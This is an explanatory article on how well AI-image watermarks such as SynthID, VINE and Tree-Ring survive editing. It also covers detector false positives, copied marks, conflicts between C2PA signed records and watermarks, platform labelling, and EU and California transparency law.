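Redrawing a fifth of the picture caused more errors than removing the mark from a quarter of it. This is probably because the embedder fits the mark to the original picture and couldn't compensate for host interference from the new content.

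A language model can repair the description after a few errors. The repaired text scored 0.86 for similarity of meaning to the original (1 means identical) when 12% of the bits were wrong, but only 0.58 when 15% were wrong. The photographs with a fifth redrawn are therefore at about the limit of what the model can repair.

The description can reveal what someone changed. One test image's description begins "An airplane flies low near modern skyscrapers". If an editor replaced the plane with a bird, the recovered text would still mention a plane. But a language model repairing a badly damaged description could insert a plausible detail that was never there.

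Tondi and colleagues didn't measure error rates after edits that redraw the whole picture, but their watermark uses medium frequencies, which are among those that Lu and colleagues found such edits remove. Tondi and colleagues' watermark also changes the picture more than VINE does, with a PSNR of about 34 dB.

### Regeneration and marks in the starting noise

Regeneration can remove invisible watermarks. *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing* cites a proof of this for marks whose total change to the pixels stays within a set limit. But regeneration also alters the picture, sometimes significantly, and some newer marks resist it better. Lu and colleagues detected one such mark, VINE-R, in more than 99% of regenerated images.

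A watermark in a diffusion model's starting noise can affect the whole composition, so it need not be a small change to a finished picture. *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing* tested eight such watermarks against five text-prompted editing methods. After one edit at the main settings, detectors found seven of the watermarks in at least 98.6% of images and the eighth, Tree-Ring, in 63% to 80%. After five successive edits with one editor, Tree-Ring's detection rate fell from 98% to 6%, while five of the other watermarks were still detectable in every image.

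These results look much better than those for FLUX.1 Kontext, but this study didn't test that model. The edits here may also have been milder, since the two studies didn't match how much they changed the images.

The benchmark also tested whether marks survive because edits happen to miss the places where the detector is most sensitive. The overlap between the edits and these places hardly helped predict which marks would survive. How clearly the detector separated marked from unmarked images before editing was a better predictor. In the two methods where the researchers varied the mark's strength, a stronger mark also left a clearer separation after editing but reduced image quality.

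### What a detector reports about a partly edited picture

Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* that the public SynthID detector gives only two results for an image, "detected" and "not detected". For video and audio, it also shows which segments carry the mark. A positive result means that a model using SynthID probably generated or edited the image, so a real photograph with one generated face could get the same result as a fully generated picture.

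A negative watermark check doesn't rule out a small AI edit. Google's *We're bringing SynthID to Reimagine in Magic Editor* (2025) warns that some edits made with its photo tool, such as changing the colour of a small background flower, may be too small to mark and detect.

MaskWM and Watermark Anything also produce a map of the marked area, but this map can look convincing even when the payload is gone. When Yao and colleagues redrew the marked region, both systems read the bits no better than chance. Yet the overlap between Watermark Anything's map and the region (the area they share divided by the total area they cover) rose from 0.29 before the edit to 0.91 after it. Redrawing is very unlikely to have made the mark easier to find, so the extractor was probably reacting to traces of the redrawing.

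*Where is the Watermark?* describes a watermark designed to break under strong editing. Its detector checks the picture block by block, so gaps in the watermark can show where the picture was edited. If the whole watermark is missing, the detector can't distinguish a heavily edited picture from one that never had a watermark.

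## What does reliable provenance need besides a mark that survives?

A watermark that survives every edit is of little use if most generators don't add one or the person checking a picture uses the wrong detector. Detectors also have to avoid false alarms, and people who rely on them need some protection against copied marks. If the file comes with a signed record of its origin, someone has to check that the record and the watermark agree.

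### When the detector finds nothing

A picture without a detectable mark may be an ordinary photograph, or it may come from a generator that adds no mark or adds one the detector can't read. It may also have had a mark that editing destroyed. In *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), OpenAI says that its public checker gives no definite result when it finds no signal.

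Suppose a journalist thinks a picture has a 50% chance of being AI-generated. Suppose also that 60% of AI pictures come from generators whose mark the detector knows, and that 90% of those marks are still readable. Out of 100 AI pictures, the detector finds a mark in 54 and misses 46. If it also finds no marks in 100 real photographs, 46 of the 146 pictures with no detected mark are AI-generated. A negative result therefore lowers the chance that the journalist's picture is AI-generated only from 50% to 32%.

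| AI pictures with a mark the detector knows | Marks still readable | Chance of AI after a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 32% |
| 60% | 100% | 29% |
| 95% | 90% | 13% |
| 95% | 100% | 5% |

In this example, a perfectly robust mark would hardly help, while wider adoption would help a lot. The real share of AI-generated images that carry a mark is uncertain. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit in which only 38% of AI image generators had adequate watermarking. The share of images with a mark could be much higher than 38%, because the largest companies make far more images than the smallest. But it is probably lower among deliberate fakes, because anyone planning to deceive people can choose a generator that adds no mark.

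### Which pictures the SynthID detector covers

On 7 October, Kohli (2026) announced Google's public SynthID detector, which also covers other companies' models, in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* lists OpenAI, the chip maker NVIDIA and the South Korean internet company Kakao as partners, with Apple to follow soon. In July, Massin (2026) also listed the audio company ElevenLabs in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, but the detector's front page showed only Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao when Rijo described it in October.

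Google says it has marked more than 180 billion images and videos since 2023 (Constantin, 2026, *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio*). The total was a little over 100 billion in May 2026. If Google counted both totals the same way, it marked more than half a billion images and videos a day between May and October.

OpenAI adopted SynthID only in May 2026, so the SynthID detector can't recognise older ChatGPT pictures. EBU Spotlight reports that Meta and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, use their own watermarks and detectors. Someone with a picture of unknown origin may therefore have to upload it to several websites, and some of the detectors are unreliable. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that only one company's dedicated public detector recognised all of the test images from that company's own generator.

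Trying several detectors also makes a false alarm more likely. If five independent detectors each wrongly flag 0.1% of unmarked images, about 0.5% of unmarked images will trigger at least one.

### How many flags are wrong

A detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% will wrongly flag about 1,000 of every million unmarked images it checks. Google's verification tools handle more than a million requests a day, so that rate could produce hundreds of wrong results daily. The true number may be much smaller, because Google's researchers used 0.1% to compare watermarks and the public detector may use a stricter threshold. Rijo found no published accuracy figures for the public detector, only a statement that it can flag unmarked files in very rare cases.

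How far someone can trust a positive result also depends on how common marked pictures are. The table shows results for a detector that checks a million pictures, finds 95% of the marked ones, and has a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| Marked pictures in the million | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 95,000 | 900 | 0.9% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 990 | 9% |
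| 1,000 | 950 | 999 | 51% |
| 100 | 95 | 1,000 | 91% |

A platform where a tenth of the pictures carry the mark could label them automatically with few mistakes. A photo agency that receives almost only real photographs would need a stricter threshold, because otherwise most of the photographers it accused would be honest. With a false positive rate of one in a million, the third row would have about one wrong flag, but the detector would also miss more marked pictures.

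### Copied marks

Someone can also cause a false alarm on purpose by transferring the mark from a generated picture to a real photograph. A politician caught on camera, for example, might want the photograph to look like an AI fake. Nemecek and colleagues cite earlier researchers who transferred open-source watermarks this way.

A watermark is easiest to copy onto another image when every image gets the same pattern, because the pattern is then valid wherever it appears. A designer can make copying harder by tying the mark to the image's content. For instance, the embedder could calculate a short fingerprint of the image's layout and include it in the payload. The detector would then calculate the fingerprint of the image it is checking and compare the two. If someone copied the mark from a beach scene to a street photograph, the payload would still contain the beach's fingerprint, and the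 detector would reject it.

The fingerprint has to stay the same after compression and small edits, so it can record only broad features. A forger might therefore succeed by generating a picture that closely resembles the photograph and copying that picture's mark onto the photograph. SynthID ties its marks to the image through training instead of an explicit fingerprint, but it has the same problem because its detector must also accept slightly changed pictures.

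A forger may be able to get a genuine mark onto a real photograph, without copying one from another image, by asking an AI editor for a minor change. Since SynthID's detector doesn't distinguish between generated and edited pictures, many people would take a positive result to mean that the whole scene was fake.

A public detector also lets forgers test their attempts. Google limits the number of daily checks and bans automated bulk checking, which should at least slow them down.

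### Signed records

The signed records mentioned in the first section usually follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. A program that creates or edits a picture adds the record in three steps.

1. It writes a list of statements about the picture, such as "an AI model created this", called a manifest.
2. It calculates a hash, a short number that depends on every byte of the picture file, and includes it in the manifest. Changing even one pixel gives a completely different hash.
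3. It signs the manifest with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the signer's public certificate.

A valid signature shows who signed the manifest and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show that the statements are true.

The record can hold much more detail than a watermark, but it is easy to lose. C2PA therefore also allows a soft binding, which links the record to the picture's appearance instead of its exact bytes. This link can be a watermark. If the watermark's payload contains an identifier, a checker can use it to look up the lost record in a database, as heise online's *Finally uniform AI labeling?* explains.

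A small payload is enough for the identifier. TrustMark's 61 message bits allow about 2.3 billion billion identifiers, or about 13 million for every image and video that Google has marked. Reading the identifier correctly is harder. A detector that looks for one known 100-bit payload can accept 75 matching bits, but a database lookup fails if even one bit of the identifier is wrong after error correction.

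Someone also has to keep the database of picture records running for as long as people share the pictures. The checker should compare the picture with a stored copy or fingerprint, because a watermark copied from another picture would lead to that picture's record.

OpenAI describes a simpler combination for its own images, in which the C2PA record provides the details and SynthID still indicates where an image came from if the record is lost.

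### When the record and the watermark disagree

In March 2026, Nemecek and colleagues showed that a picture can have a valid signed record and a readable watermark that contradict each other. They generated 500 images with Stable Diffusion XL, marked them with Pixel Seal, and made two signed versions of each. One version's record listed the image as created by an AI model. The other's listed it as edited by a person in a photo program and omitted the field for AI origin. C2PA doesn't require that field, so the researchers didn't have to forge a signature or break any encryption.

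They then uploaded one of the images to Content Credentials Verify, a public website that reads C2PA records but doesn't check for watermarks. With the first record, the website identified the image as AI-generated. With the second, it described the image as edited by a person and didn't mention AI. Its only warning was that it didn't recognise the researchers' home-made certificate. A certificate from an approved company would have avoided this warning.

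The researchers' remedy is to check both signals and compare them.

| Valid signed record | AI watermark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No | Not found | No evidence either way |
| No | Found | Evidence of AI, but no details |
| Yes | Not found | Only the record to go on |
| Yes, and it discloses AI | Found | The signals agree |
| Yes, but it doesn't mention AI | Found | Contradiction |

This check classified all 3,500 test images correctly, including images that the researchers had compressed, slightly cropped or put through a simulated screenshot before signing. The lowest bit accuracy in any marked image was 0.90, and the check required only 0.75. If an unmarked image's bits were fair coin flips, its chance of matching at least 75% of a 256-bit payload would be less than one in a quadrillion.

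The perfect score is mainly evidence that Pixel Seal survives mild edits, because the rules in the table always give the right answer if the program reads both signals correctly. If a heavier edit had erased the watermark before signing, only the misleading record would have remained, and the check would have found no contradiction. Nemecek and colleagues call this failure arguably more dangerous than the contradiction itself.

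A contradiction between the watermark and the signed metadata doesn't show which one is misleading. The signer may have hidden the picture's origin, or someone may have copied the watermark from another image. An artist may also have honestly recorded an edit to an AI picture without thinking to mention the picture's origin. A contradiction is a good reason for a person to look more closely, but it isn't proof of fraud.

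Nemecek and colleagues also suggest that C2PA could require programs to check for a watermark before they sign a record. This would catch the problem earlier, but each program would need access to many companies' detectors.

They knew of no existing service that compared the two signals. OpenAI's checker, released two months later, looks for both, and OpenAI says it reports which ones it finds. Users can at least see both results, but only for files that OpenAI's tools have processed.

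### Whether platforms show a label

Most people who see a picture online won't upload it to a detector, so they depend on the platform to read the available signals and show a label. In March 2026, Indicator tested whether platforms do this, and IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, summarised the results. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, but each missed one company's pictures.

| Platform | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
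|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | Labelled | Labelled | Not labelled |
| Pinterest | Labelled | Not labelled | Labelled |

YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI but missed pictures from Meta, as did TikTok. Instagram, which Meta owns, labelled only some of Meta's pictures.

IPTC attributes most of the gaps to differences in metadata. OpenAI and Google state the AI origin in a C2PA record, while Meta uses an ordinary photo-metadata field that IPTC designed. LinkedIn seems to read only C2PA records, and Instagram only the IPTC field. Pinterest reads both, but it can't interpret the more complex C2PA records that Google uses.

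In these cases, the platform could have labelled the picture if its software had read the right field. A more robust watermark wouldn't have helped unless the platform also checked for it. IPTC recommends that AI companies use both kinds of metadata. The advice makes sense given these results, though IPTC has an interest in promoting its own standard.

### What the law means by robust

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies to mark the output of their generative AI systems in a machine-readable way. Their methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". Companies can take into account cost, the state of the art and the limits of different types of content, which might excuse weaker marks on nearly uniform images.

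The duty took effect for new systems on 2 August 2026, shortly after the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act. Systems already on the market have until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026).

Article 50(2) doesn't specify which edits a mark must survive, how strong those edits may be, or how many marks a detector may miss. A test must set all three, and these choices can decide whether a watermark passes. In Google's comparison, for example, TrustMark-Q survived compression but often failed after spatial edits, and the article doesn't settle whether that counts as robust. It also doesn't specify whether detecting the mark is enough or the payload must be readable, although SynthID-O's results differed on these two measures.

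The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) offers companies a voluntary way to comply. It says no single technique is currently good enough for most content, so companies that sign it must generally use both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark on images. According to IPTC's *EU AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026), they must also keep existing metadata, where feasible, when their AI systems transform someone else's file.

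Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies that sign the code can use their own documented tests to show that they comply, and the authorities may review those tests. This is a weak safeguard, because a company can choose to test edits that its watermark handles well. Google and Meta each came first in their own comparisons. Mondaq's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which describes an earlier draft, mentions compression, resizing and format changes as examples of what a mark should survive. Most current watermarks handle compression much better than cropping or rotation.

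Article 50(2) requires AI output to be "detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". It does not require a mark to be undetectable, which is nearly the opposite aim and the one edge-adaptive steganography was designed for. A company could still use a mark that only its own detector can find, as long as people can get the result. "Imperceptible" in the code refers to what people can see or hear, so a watermark can comply even if a steganalysis program easily detects it.

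California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day as the EU rules. Indicator reports that it requires AI providers accessible in the state with at least a million monthly users to offer a public detector. A public detector could help show how robust the marks are, because outsiders can run their own tests, as Reuters did with Meta's cropped pictures.
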